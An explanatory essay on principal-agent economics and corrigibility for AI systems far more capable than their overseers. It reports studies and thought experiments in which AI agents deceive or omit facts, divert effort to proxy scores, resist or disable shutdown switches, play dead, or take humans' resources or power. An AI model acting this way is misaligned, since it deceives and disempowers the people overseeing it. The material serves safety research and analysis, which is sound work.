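Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put language models in the engineer's position. They gave each model a number between 0 and 1, told it its own bias and the payoff rule, and asked it to write a short message to a decision maker. The full study covered eight models, five levels of bias and five versions of the instructions, with about 39,600 messages.

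The decision maker was a statistical rule. For each model, Hasani Balyani and colleagues used the messages and true numbers to estimate what each message meant. They then measured how much information the messages carried, on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for full information:

| Bias | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
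| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

These averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B because 16% of its messages broke the required format. They cover neutral instructions, instructions that stressed honesty, and instructions that told the model to maximise its own payoff. Whether the instructions stressed honesty or payoff made almost no difference.

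The models generally reported the true number plus their bias instead of using intervals. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A mayor who took reports at face value would give the models a reason to exaggerate this way. But the statistical rule learned to subtract the bias, so it could recover the true number almost exactly from the reports.

In laboratory studies that Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite, people also reveal less as interests diverge, but often still more than theory predicts.

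The researchers then told the models how many intervals the equilibrium would have. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. A model that stated a correct interval may not have worked it out, since the formula is standard and probably appears in the training data. When the researchers gave an impossible number of intervals instead, only Gemini 3.5 Flash often ignored it and stated a correct interval, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

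The hint increased the models' losses in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, because intervals don't help an adviser facing this decision maker. At a bias of 0.12, the adviser loses about 0.050 on average in the equilibrium, while the models typically lost only about 0.016 when they added their bias to the true number. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore don't treat the results as evidence of honesty, and say the experiment can't show what the models would do if vagueness benefited them.

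*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) uses a setting where the decision maker is easier to mislead. Five language models took turns as sender and receiver in simulated recruitment, insurance claims and used-car sales. The sender paid for each explicit claim, and the receiver could pay to check some claims. If a fully reliable check contradicted a claim, the sender also paid a penalty.

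In one example, a sender submitting an insurance claim reports a laboratory test and plays up the symptoms, but leaves out the patient's risk factors. The receiver checks part of the claim and becomes suspicious about what is missing, but draws the wrong conclusion from the omission and judges the claim too favourably.

Senders in the tournament switched between inventing, exaggerating and omitting information, depending on what the receiver could check. Models that did well as senders often did badly as receivers, so a model's skill at persuading others is a poor guide to how well it would resist persuasion. Receivers made better decisions after Mahmud and colleagues gave them a summary of the best play from earlier games, so practice against strong senders may help weaker principals too. However, the experiment only tested language models as receivers, not people.

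### An adviser that learns by trial and error

An adviser that learns from experience may also be more informative than it could be in the equilibrium. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies an adviser that uses Q-learning. It keeps a running estimate of how well each message has worked in each state, usually sends the one with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another at random. The principal knows the adviser's current policy and always chooses her best response to it.

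Calvano and colleagues prove that a biased adviser's messages never settle. In their simulations, the adviser sends the same message for every state above a threshold. Below the threshold, nearly every state has its own message, and the adviser keeps drifting towards the message for the next state up. The principal reinterprets each message, and the adviser drifts again. The same escalation made the engineer's exact reports unbelievable, but here the principal can keep up with it. Both do better than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium.

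An adviser with no bias learns to communicate well even if its messages mean nothing at first. With 21 possible states, any policy it settles on gives the principal at least 98% of the benefit of full information, though the principal never got the full benefit in 1,000 simulations from each of two starting points. The adviser occasionally sends messages at random, so the principal cautiously chooses acts closer to the middle of the range. The adviser compensates by exaggerating, until the most extreme states share a message.

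These results depend on a principal who can follow every change in the adviser's language, which is difficult for someone much less capable than her adviser. The adviser also doesn't anticipate how she will reinterpret its messages, though a far more capable agent probably would. If that foresight led it back to the Crawford–Sobel equilibrium, both of them would be worse off.

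## When goals differ: payment, trade and the power to intervene

An engineer who wants a higher flood wall than the mayor does will still tell her about the river, because the mayor decides how high to build it. But when an agent's goals are unrelated to the principal's, it gains from dealing with her only if she can give it something it wants or withhold something it needs. She might offer money, labour or permission, or threaten to stop paying, deal with a rival or shut the agent down. As the capability gap widens, most of these offers and threats matter less to the agent, but some lose importance much faster than others.

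### The participation constraint and agency rents

In economics, the participation constraint is the requirement that a contract give the agent at least as much as its best alternative without the principal, since otherwise the agent will refuse. Anything the agent gets above that minimum is an agency rent. Rents usually arise because the principal can't see how well the agent is working.

Suppose a homeowner hires a roofer. A proper repair is worth $20,000 to her and costs him $2,000 in effort. A careless one costs him nothing and is worth nothing to her. She can't judge roofs, so she pays him only if the roof passes an inspection, which 90% of proper repairs and 50% of careless ones do. He does the job properly only if

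0.9 × fee − 2,000 ≥ 0.5 × fee,

so the fee has to be at least $5,000. On average he then receives $4,500 for $2,000 of effort. If he has nothing better to do with his time, the other $2,500 is his rent. If she could judge the work herself, she could pay him $2,000 for a proper repair and he would get no rent.

Greater skill can raise or lower the roofer's rent. If his skill reduces the effort cost of a proper repair to $200, his rent falls to $250. But if he is good at disguising careless work, so that 80% of it passes inspection, the fee rises to $20,000 and his rent to $16,000. If 85% of it passes, she would have to pay him $36,000 on average, so she won't hire him, and he would gain by making his work easier to inspect.

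The fee also depends on what he could earn elsewhere. If he could earn $3,000 in the same time, she would have to pay him at least $5,000 on average. If he could earn more than $18,000, no fee would suit them both, because the repair is worth only $18,000 after subtracting his effort. A far more capable agent may often have alternatives this good.

### Do economic models cover a very weak principal?

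The economist Robin Hanson used the research on agency to criticise a forecast by Paul Christiano, in which AI systems with goals that differ from people's gradually gain control of the future. Hanson read this as a prediction that agency rents would become enormous as agents became more capable. He pointed out that economists usually assume agents reason perfectly, and that their models don't predict disaster. He imagined a twelve-year-old king choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would be worse off with cleverer ones.

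Christiano replied that these models also assume a principal who reasons perfectly. He thought the child would lose out when a neighbouring king got cleverer advisers, because the child would have to leave more and more to his own advisers to keep up.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in 2020. After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Hanson maintains that models of this sort exist and don't show huge extra rents. There are too few such models to settle much.

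Carlier and Davidson also found that most models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take. They therefore can't be used to estimate how likely an agent is to do something harmful that the principal never thought of. A few models allow for unforeseen actions, but economists told Carlier and Davidson that the results follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson replied that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful, and that critics can complain about unrealistic assumptions in any theory.

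Part of the disagreement was about what Christiano was predicting. He told Carlier and Davidson that his forecast didn't require unusually large rents. Agents could collect ordinary rents and do the damage later, using the wealth and influence they had built up. Agency models measure the rents an agent collects but not how it uses them.

Hanson is right that intelligence alone doesn't make rents large, as the skilled roofer shows. But the model doesn't cover a roofer who could simply take the house. Most of the research assumes that courts will enforce any contract, and Carlier and Davidson think this is plausible only while agents are about as capable as people, or while other powerful AI systems enforce the contracts. They add that people would stop using agents that they couldn't hold to a contract. That seems too optimistic, since people might not discover the problem until they already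 depended on the agents.

Carlier and Davidson also suggest that competition could keep rents down, because AI systems are easy to copy. But competition may not help much when the principal can't judge the work. A rival roofer could offer to do the job for $3,000, but at that price he would have no reason to do it properly.

### When the owner can't enforce good work

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies firms that give an AI agent computing capacity and know its goals but can't enforce how it uses that capacity. The agent values the firm's expected profit, perhaps because profits pay for its computing. It also values a proxy score, such as the number of tests it passes without solving the real problem. It diverts capacity to the score until the expected profit lost by diverting another hour of computing would outweigh the gain in score.

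For example, suppose diverting b hours gives a score of 3 × ln(1 + b) and an hour of useful work earns a profit of 1. The agent diverts 2 hours. If many agents do the same, firms need fewer workers, wages fall, and useful AI work becomes more profitable. If an hour of useful work then earns 1.5, the agent diverts only 1 hour.

But in Pinter's model, diversion also raises the risk of an accident that destroys part of every firm's output. If that risk reduces the expected profit from an hour of useful work to 0.75, the agent diverts 3 hours. The two effects work against each other, so the same economy can settle into either low or high diversion.

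The market restrains this agent only because the agent wants the firm to make money. If it cared only about the score, it would divert everything. Pinter also assumes that each agent is too small to affect wages. A single controller directing the agents of many firms takes into account that diversion lowers its wage bill and raises its risk of accidents, so it can divert either more or less than separate agents would.

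Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values for the model's parameters. Their central estimates imply little diversion, but they are guesses, not measurements.

### Comparative advantage

A principal who can't control an agent might still have something to sell it. The economic theory of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an agent and a principal can each make two goods, P and Q:

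| | P per hour | Q per hour | Q given up to make one P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Principal | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent is 500 times better at making P and 1,000 times better at making Q. But the principal gives up less Q for each P, so she has a comparative advantage in P. Any price between 0.5 and 1 Q per P benefits them both.

At a price of 0.75 Q per P, she can work for an hour, make 2 P and sell them for 1.5 Q, which is half a unit more than if she had made Q herself. The agent also saves half a unit, because it would have given up 2 Q to make those 2 P. Half a unit is a 50% raise for her, but the agent can make that much in 1.8 seconds. If explaining the job, checking her work and collecting the goods take the agent more than 1.8 seconds for each hour she works, it does better to make the P itself. Even at the lowest price she would accept, the agent would save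 only 3.6 seconds for each hour she works.

If the agent becomes ten times faster at making both goods, the saving at the same price falls to 0.18 seconds. Her comparative advantage is as large as before, but the agent is much less likely to save more time than it spends dealing with her.

Trading with more people doesn't remove this limit. If dealing with them took no time, the agent could spend each hour making Q, trade it for the output of about 667 people, and end up with 1,333 P instead of 1,000. But if each person takes up more than 1.8 seconds of the agent's time per hour, the agent loses by trading with any of them.

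In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest that comparative advantage may keep people valuable to AI systems long after those systems surpass them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead expects people to remain useful for a while in checking AI work and deciding what AI systems should aim for, but calls their advantage in setting aims "strictly provisional". An agent whose goals are unrelated to people's might not want either service, unless it has to satisfy human customers.

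### Trading compared with taking

The theorem compares trade with no trade, not with taking the partner's resources. Suppose the land and energy that support the principal for an hour could instead run another copy of the agent for one minute. The copy would make about 16.7 Q, over 30 times what the agent saves by trading with her. An agent that didn't care about her and could take those resources safely would gain more by taking them than by trading.

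Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks what might restrain a far more capable agent that gives no weight to people's welfare. In the model, the agent wants zinc that people own. If they would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it, their threat to punish is credible, so the agent buys the zinc.

If the agent is too strong to punish, it may still hold back to protect its future income. People who lose everything might move to a rival agent's territory or, if they can't leave, produce less. Let S be what the agent gets by taking everything now, s what it gets in each later period if it does, and T what it gets in every period by taking only part. The agent multiplies the value of a payoff by δ for each period it has to wait. It takes only part when

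δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the agent holds back as long as δ is at least 0.78. Thompson expects a digital agent to be patient enough, since it needn't die. On this view, making AI systems short-sighted so that they will seek less power could make a powerful one more predatory.

But patience protects people only if they produce more for the agent than it could produce with their resources. Suppose the agent could run the zinc mines itself and get 40 a period. Then s is greater than T, and the agent does better by taking everything, however patient it is. Thompson argues that it would leave the mining to people because it has better uses for its time. This argument again relies on comparative advantage, and it may not hold if the agent can easily build machines to do the mining.

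In Thompson's last case, the agent has only one chance to take anything. People can produce just enough for themselves, which leaves little worth stealing, and agree to produce more only if the agent pays in advance. If the agent values the extra zinc at 10 and could get 9 by ignoring them, it will pay as long as waiting for delivery reduces the zinc's value by no more than 10%. An agent with better alternatives will accept less waiting.

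### Ants, bees and cheaper substitutes

People who expect a superintelligent AI to have no use for humans sometimes say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, thinks this is because humans can't tell ants what to do or what they would get in return, not because ants have nothing to offer. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as clearing pipes, chasing away other insects or cleaning the outsides of tall buildings.

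Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5. For that it could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. Even simple messages would help both sides. If people could promise ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, the ants wouldn't need to be poisoned.

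People can't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them, but an AI system could talk to people. It might not need to explain its most advanced ideas to make a useful deal. But Grace concedes that ants can do things humans can't, while AI systems may eventually be able to do everything people do.

One reply to Grace lists four conditions for trading with ants: people could communicate with them easily, the ants would keep their bargains, they could do some useful job reliably, and nobody could build a cheaper replacement for them. The reply argues that humans would fail the last condition if they tried to trade with a superintelligence.

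*Will AI find us useful to keep around?* makes the same point more generally, arguing that almost no task goes better with people involved once a superintelligence can do it. It cites chess and medical diagnosis as early examples. It also argues that happy, healthy, free people are hardly ever the most efficient way to get something done. If an AI wanted a variety of opinions, it could design many different AI minds, which would use less energy than people.

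AI systems don't yet provide that variety. Shi and colleagues found that leading models tend to make similar errors. But people probably won't keep this advantage, because developers could train models to be more varied.

Other writers use examples from biology to argue for mutual benefit. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves leave the young alone because the monkeys make it easier to catch rodents. Humans could wipe out bees but protect them for pollination. These writers argue that greater ability makes it easier to cooperate with weaker creatures or avoid them, as well as to destroy them, so there is no reason to expect destruction to become more common.

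The argument shows that a large gap in ability needn't lead to conflict, but the bees are a mixed example. Beekeepers breed them, move their hives and replace their honey with syrup. Humans also lack a cheap substitute for pollinators, and many would stop keeping bees if they had one.

The case for mutual benefit is therefore weak where the principal sells labour, since a capable enough agent can find a replacement. It is stronger where she could get in the agent's way, because paying her may take fewer resources than fighting her. Getting rid of ants that refused to leave would take a homeowner time and poison, so it makes sense to pay them in honey, but only until a poison becomes available that takes less time and money than the honey.

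### Bargains in place of conflict

Salib and Goldstein model what happens when people and an AI with different goals can each try to disable the other permanently. Their AI is moderately powerful, so it might win a conflict but could also lose. The numbers are illustrative, with the humans' payoff first:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
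| Humans leave AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both end up with a payoff of 1,000 even though both would prefer peace. Legal penalties wouldn't deter the AI, because it already expects people to shut it down or retrain it if they can. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Both sides could then gain from trade, and the AI would have something to lose.

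However, the gains would have to be large. With these payoffs, trade would have to raise the value of peace from 3,000 to 5,000 before a side that expected peace had no reason to attack. Even then, each side would attack if it expected the other to.

How much the principal would have to offer depends on the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose the agent could win everything in a conflict with probability p and would otherwise get nothing. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it will accept any certain share above p. If its utility is the square root of its share, fighting has an expected utility of p, while a certain share x has a utility of √x. It therefore accepts x if

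x > p².

| Chance of winning (p) | Share a risk-neutral agent requires | Share required with square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The agent's risk aversion helps the principal most when the outcome is uncertain. At p = 0.5 she can keep three-quarters of everything instead of half, but at p = 0.95 she keeps only about a tenth. She can keep more if fighting is destructive. If fighting would destroy half of everything, an agent with square-root utility would settle for 0.125 of the original total at p = 0.5 and 0.45 at p = 0.95. But a far more capable agent might win without doing much damage.

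*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to have a utility function that levels off much sooner:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. No amount of money can raise this above 1, and a few hundred dollars bring it close. Suppose such an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. It will accept about $394, which comes to roughly 10 cents a day if it discounts future payments at 10% a year.

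With this function, even an AI that is 95% sure of winning would accept about $321 if it were 99% sure of being paid. With square-root utility and the same beliefs, it would want 92% of everything. But with either function, no payment will satisfy an AI that thinks winning is at least as likely as being paid. An AI that is almost certain to win will therefore refuse, because it would have to be even more certain that people would pay.

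An AI can also be too risk-averse. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives the example of one that would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. The proposal also depends on developers instilling the right attitude to risk in an AI even when its other goals turn out wrong. The paper argues that this is feasible because developers can reward risk aversion accurately and many degrees of it would work.

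In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill explains why a deal with a risk-neutral AI would be so expensive. If the world economy is worth about a quadrillion dollars, an AI with a 50% chance of taking it over would want more than $500 trillion. A deal would be affordable only while the AI's chance of success was tiny. MacAskill thinks rebellions are rare in rich democracies partly because most people there have a lot to lose and not much more to gain.

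The principal also has to make her promise believable, which is harder when she is the weaker side. MacAskill notes that an AI can't sue a company that breaks its word, and that it may suspect the offer is only a test. A long record of paying AI systems would help, as reputation does in other repeated dealings.

Critics of the proposal object that payments may only delay a conflict until the agent is more likely to win it. An agent with square-root utility might accept a quarter of everything while it has a 50% chance of winning, then ask for 90% once that chance reaches 95%. The paper's answer is that people can use the time to pay less powerful AIs for safety research and for revealing that their own goals are wrong. But people can pay only for work they can judge, so, like the homeowner with her roofer, they might have to pay a great deal for research that merely looks good.

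### Intervention as a cost and as a correction

Whether an agent needs payment to accept the principal's oversight depends on whether it expects her to correct it usefully. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that her power to intervene is purely a disadvantage to an agent that expects no useful correction, but a benefit to one that expects her to catch its errors.

An agent can value some corrections even if its goals differ from the principal's. Suppose a mining agent wants ore and the principal wants a clean river. Out of every 100 blasts the agent plans, two would flood the mine, and the agent would lose 500 from each flood. The principal notices one of these blasts and stops it, because the flood would also pollute the river. She also stops ten other blasts that would have dirtied the water but produced ore worth 20 each. Her oversight saves the agent 500 but loses it 200 worth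 of ore, so the agent gains 300 overall.

Suppose the agent's surveys improve until only one blast in 1,000 would flood the mine. If she still notices half of the dangerous blasts and blocks as many harmless ones as before, her oversight saves the agent 25 per 100 blasts but still costs it 200. The agent would then want at least 175 from her per 100 blasts to accept her oversight.

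## Designs meant to keep the agent engaged at any level of capability

The mining agent with excellent surveys loses ore by accepting the principal's oversight, so she has to compensate it or go without oversight. A designer could instead try to build an agent that accepts oversight whether or not her corrections are useful to it. This design would not depend on the principal knowing something the agent doesn't, so it might work at any capability gap. But an agent that lets her stop it may still never ask her anything or tell her what it is doing, and being able to stop it helps her little if she can't tell when she should.

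Nate Soares and three co-authors introduced the term "corrigibility" in 2015 with a list of criteria, which *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* restates. The agent should shut down when asked, do nothing to prevent or cause its own shutdown, make sure any agents it builds also obey, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. The criteria don't require it to seek advice.

### Indifference to the off switch

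One way to stop an agent from resisting shutdown is to compensate it. This method, utility indifference, comes from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, and Soares and colleagues examined it in detail. The agent has a normal goal, U_N, and a shutdown goal, U_S, which rewards it for switching itself off. Its overall utility is

U_N if nobody presses the button,
U_S + θ if somebody does,

where θ = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed].

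If p is the probability that somebody presses the button, the agent expects

(1 − p) × E[U_N | not pressed] + p × (E[U_S | pressed] + θ) = E[U_N | not pressed].

Rob's expected payoff no longer depends on p, the probability that Alice presses the button. Suppose Rob expects to make a garden worth 10 if Alice leaves it running, and shutting down is worth 1. Then θ is 9, and adding it to the shutdown payoff also gives 10. Rob therefore gains nothing by hiding the button or pressing it itself. Once Alice has pressed it, Rob can no longer change θ, so it does best to shut down.

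The known weakness is that Rob doesn't care whether the button works. If a mower cuts the cable and reconnecting it would take effort worth 0.1, Rob expects 10 from leaving the cable cut and 9.9 from repairing it, so it doesn't make the repair. It would even cut the cable itself to save a little digging. For the same reason, it might build helper robots without an off switch.

The formula also gives Rob a strange reason to get itself shut down. Suppose the soil is equally likely to be good, making the garden worth 10, or poor, making it worth 2, so the garden's expected value is 6. If Rob can arrange for Alice to press the button only when the soil is poor, the garden's expected value given that she hasn't pressed it rises to 10. Soares and colleagues called this managing the news. The remedy is to use the garden's expected value if something outside Rob's control kept the button from being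 pressed, whatever the soil. This value is 6 whether or not Rob makes the arrangement with the button.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent that reasons in this corrected way. It plans as if the button will never do anything, so it won't spend resources on protecting the button. They also point out that if the agent learns that its operator expects the button to work and would scrap a machine that ignored it, the agent may decide to play dead when the operator presses it. Playing dead loses the agent reward, so it may then try to persuade the operator not to press the button, or to gain enough power that the threat of being scrapped no longer matters.

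The formula doesn't depend on how much Alice knows, so Rob stays indifferent even if the gap between them widens. But a wider gap gives Rob more ways to disable the button as a side effect of doing something useful. Alice also has to work out for herself when to press the button, because an indifferent Rob has no reason to warn her.

### No preference about how long to run

Elliott Thornley and colleagues propose a different kind of neutrality. Their agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. It prefers ten flower beds in two hours to nine in the same time, but has no preference between any one-hour result and any two-hour result.

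Having no preference between two options differs from valuing them equally. If Rob valued five beds in one hour and ten beds in two hours exactly equally, adding one flower to either option would make Rob prefer that option. If Rob has no preference between them, the extra flower doesn't create one, so Rob won't give up anything to make one length of time more likely than another.

Suppose Rob can leave the switch alone or spend some time hiding it:

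| | Chance of shutdown after one hour | Beds if shut down after one hour | Beds if it runs for two hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Hide the switch | 10% | 4 | 9 | 8.5 |

An agent that maximises the average number of beds hides the switch. Thornley's agent compares the options separately at each length, and rejects an option if another does at least as well at every length and better at some. Leaving the switch alone gives more beds in both columns, so Thornley's agent leaves it alone.

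But although the design removes Rob's motive for resisting shutdown, it doesn't give Rob a motive for keeping shutdown possible. By the same comparison, Rob would not repair a broken switch, since the repair would also reduce the number of beds at both lengths. And if the quickest route to the flower beds happened to bury the switch, Rob would take it, because it could then plant slightly more at each length.

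This approach also depends on the agent keeping the gaps in its preferences. Thornley and colleagues try to instil these gaps by training an agent to choose at random between trajectory lengths. The gaps may be easier to verify in a small agent than in one that can redesign itself and might come to see them as a fault.

### When obeying is enough to help the principal

An agent can obey every shutdown order and still do harm, if the orders don't come when they should. In 2023 Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt separated what the agent has to do from what the human has to do. In the off-switch setting, their conditions are:

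- **Obedience:** if the human orders a shutdown, the agent shuts down.
- **Vigilance:** the human orders a shutdown whenever, on the information she has, the proposed act is worth less to her on average than stopping.
- **Caution:** shutting down at the outset is worth at least 0 to her on average.

Shutdown instructability combines vigilance, obedience and caution. A vigilant human always picks whichever of acting and stopping looks better, an obedient agent does what she picked, and caution means that stopping is worth at least 0 to her on average. Together, these conditions provably guarantee the human an expected benefit of at least 0. Caution can fail when stopping is dangerous, for instance if the agent is flying a plane.

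The principal needs little knowledge to be vigilant. Suppose she sees only a green or a red light for each act. Nine out of ten green acts are worth 10 to her and the tenth is worth −60, so green acts are worth 3 on average. Red acts are worth −5. If she approves the green acts and stops the red ones, she gains on average, even though she can't tell which green acts will be bad.

The principal does need to understand correctly what a green light means. If the agent has some influence over which acts get one, she has to understand how it uses that influence. A large gap in reasoning makes this much harder, so it threatens her vigilance even though it leaves the agent's obedience intact.

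Carey and Everitt also analyse non-obstruction. An agent is non-obstructive if, for each goal the principal might have, she does at least as well with the agent switched on as with it off. The definition doesn't mention orders. For example, Rob is obstructive if it digs flower beds where Alice would otherwise have made a pond. The condition is hard to meet for every possible goal, and a weaker principal would find it hard to check because she would have to know what the agent would do if she wanted something else.

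### Putting deference first

In the off-switch game, deferring has to earn its place against the agent's own judgment. *Core Safety Values*, by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi, removes the contest by rewarding deference directly and giving it more weight than everything else. The agent adds up five scores:

| Priority | Score | How the agent earns it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for proposing an act and waiting; −1 for acting alone or shutting itself down |
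| 2 | Switch access | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as if the agent had done nothing; less otherwise |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true; −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Caution | 0 if its move leaves a chosen set of other quantities unchanged, including its own values; less otherwise |
| 5 | Task | The usefulness of the result, between −B and B |

Nayebi motivates this with a proof that no single ordinary reward can make an agent meet all of Soares's criteria in every environment of a certain type. In these environments, shutdown earns 0 forever, some catastrophes earn a positive reward, and the agent can tamper with its reward to get more than twice the normal maximum. A reward maximiser will prefer such a catastrophe to shutdown, so the result mostly follows from the set-up.

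The five scores still add up to a single number, but their weights prevent lower priorities from outbidding higher ones. If α₁ to α₅ are the weights, the most important condition is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

For example, let B be 1, let the smallest penalty for an incautious act be 0.1, and let the weights be 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1. Proposing an act instead of carrying it out alone gains the agent 68 points on deference. Acting alone could gain it at most 44 + 21 + 2 = 67 points in truthfulness, caution and usefulness, so it always defers.

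Nayebi proves that this holds for one round of the partially observable off-switch game, whatever each side knows and however irrational the human is. The deference value Δ no longer matters. An agent with these weights would wait for the toddler in the self-driving car to decide, and even for a principal who was wrong every time. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, because an agent can meet the corrigibility criteria and do harm on average, or violate them and do good. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt do.

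In practice, an agent would have to learn its scores from data and would make some mistakes. Nayebi shows that the chance of a failure, meaning that the agent fails to defer, lies or takes an incautious step, is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × scoring error).

C is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins. With the weights above, the margins are 1, 21 and 0.1, so C is about 11. If the two errors in the brackets add up to 0.01, the chance of failure is at most about 11%.

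Heavier weights on safety (500, 350, 300, 200 and 1) lower C to 0.063, but they also magnify the scoring error, which applies to the weighted total. If each of the five scores might be off by 0.01 in the same direction, the total could be off by 13.5. The formula's limit on the chance of failure would then be above 100%, which guarantees nothing. To bring that limit down to 1%, even with perfect planning, each score would have to be accurate to about 0.00003 in every situation.

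The guarantee for many rounds is weaker still. An agent that cares about the future might accept a penalty now to earn more later. To rule this out, Nayebi assumes that each safety margin exceeds a measure of everything at stake in later rounds. Given the conditions on the weights, this is possible only if the agent values the next round less than a tenth as much as the current one. At that rate of discounting, the upper bound on the probability of failure over ten rounds also includes a factor of more than a billion. The guarantee that the human benefits requires the worst safe round to be worth at least as much to her as the best possible round.

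Nayebi presents the framework as a guide to what developers should estimate, not as a method ready for use in language models. The framework's logic doesn't depend on a competent principal, but the accuracy it needs probably gets harder to achieve as the agent meets situations that people can't score.

This agent consults the principal about everything, but it doesn't have to tell her much, because saying nothing earns it the full score for truthfulness. If its task score reflects what she wants, it has some reason to explain a danger she would want to avoid, but the task score has the lowest priority of the five scores. If the task score is wrong, the agent may have no reason to explain the danger at all.

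### Handing over when the future looks unfamiliar

In Ebtekar and Cohen's own design, the agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that they could fall as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has a lot to lose and little to gain, which they call "Golden Handcuffs". Whenever the value it predicts for its own best plan drops to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, who may be a person or another AI system.

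A small chance of disaster is enough to trigger this. If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L forever, its predicted value is at most

1 − (L + 1) × p.

With L = 1,000, it hands over once p reaches about 0.2%. With L = 1,000,000, two chances in a million are enough.

The agent becomes worried about new events because it considers every world that a computer program could simulate. Some of these worlds are pleasant until somebody opens the gates of a certain reservoir, and terrible ever after. As long as the gates have stayed shut, no amount of good experience can rule those worlds out. The agent gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, so it worries most about new events that are simple to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own plans will never be the first to cause an event E if

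L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. An event that takes ten more bits to describe requires an L about 1,000 times larger.

The agent also hands control to the mentor at random to learn from it, but does so less and less often. If the agent values each step 90% as much as the one before, the mentor is in control about 19% of the time around the millionth step and 3% around the billionth. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all of the time, and that it hands over control for safety only a limited number of times on average.

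Mentoring suits a weaker principal better than a veto does, because the mentor only needs to know something safe to do and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous act. But she still has to act safely in whatever situation the agent has created, which may be unlike any she has faced.

The design also sacrifices part of the agent's advantage over the mentor. It treats good and bad novelties alike, so the agent may never achieve results that are simple to describe but beyond the mentor's ability, which could include a cure for a disease. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that they are safe. The agent as defined is also impossible to compute exactly. It might build a successor without the handcuffs, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

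### Choosing when to ask

An agent that must wait for approval of every act isn't much use to a busy principal. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) let both sides learn when oversight is worthwhile. At each step the agent either acts on its own or asks, and at the same moment the human either trusts it or oversees it. She can change or stop the act only if the agent has asked and she is overseeing, so her ability to intervene depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

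Overman and Bayati look for a condition under which the human can't lose when the agent decides to ask less. They assume that each side's expected payoff has two parts:

agent's payoff = shared part + part that depends only on the human's policy,
human's payoff = shared part + part that depends only on the agent's policy.

Suppose the agent stops asking in some situation and gains by it. The human's policy hasn't changed, so the gain must come from the part of the payoff that they share. She therefore gains too, as long as the separate part of her payoff doesn't fall. Overman and Bayati call this requirement the ask-burden assumption. It fails if she benefits from the questions themselves, as a junior doctor might learn from a more experienced colleague's questions.

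If the payoffs don't have this form, the guarantee weakens. Suppose each side has private rewards of up to κ per step, on top of a shared reward. When the agent gains by asking less, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is how much each side values the next step relative to the current one. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the human could lose up to 40.

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to give both sides the same reward. In one test, Overman and Bayati penalized both players 50 for each unsafe move, 0.1 for each question and 0.1 for each act of oversight. In a single step, oversight therefore improves the expected reward if the chance of an unsafe move is above 0.4%. The agent had learned to cross a simulated grid before the researchers added lava to its usual route. The overseer could see which moves led into lava but knew nothing about the goal, and oversight replaced the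 agent's move with a random safe one. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the two players ended up asking and overseeing about 28% of the time.

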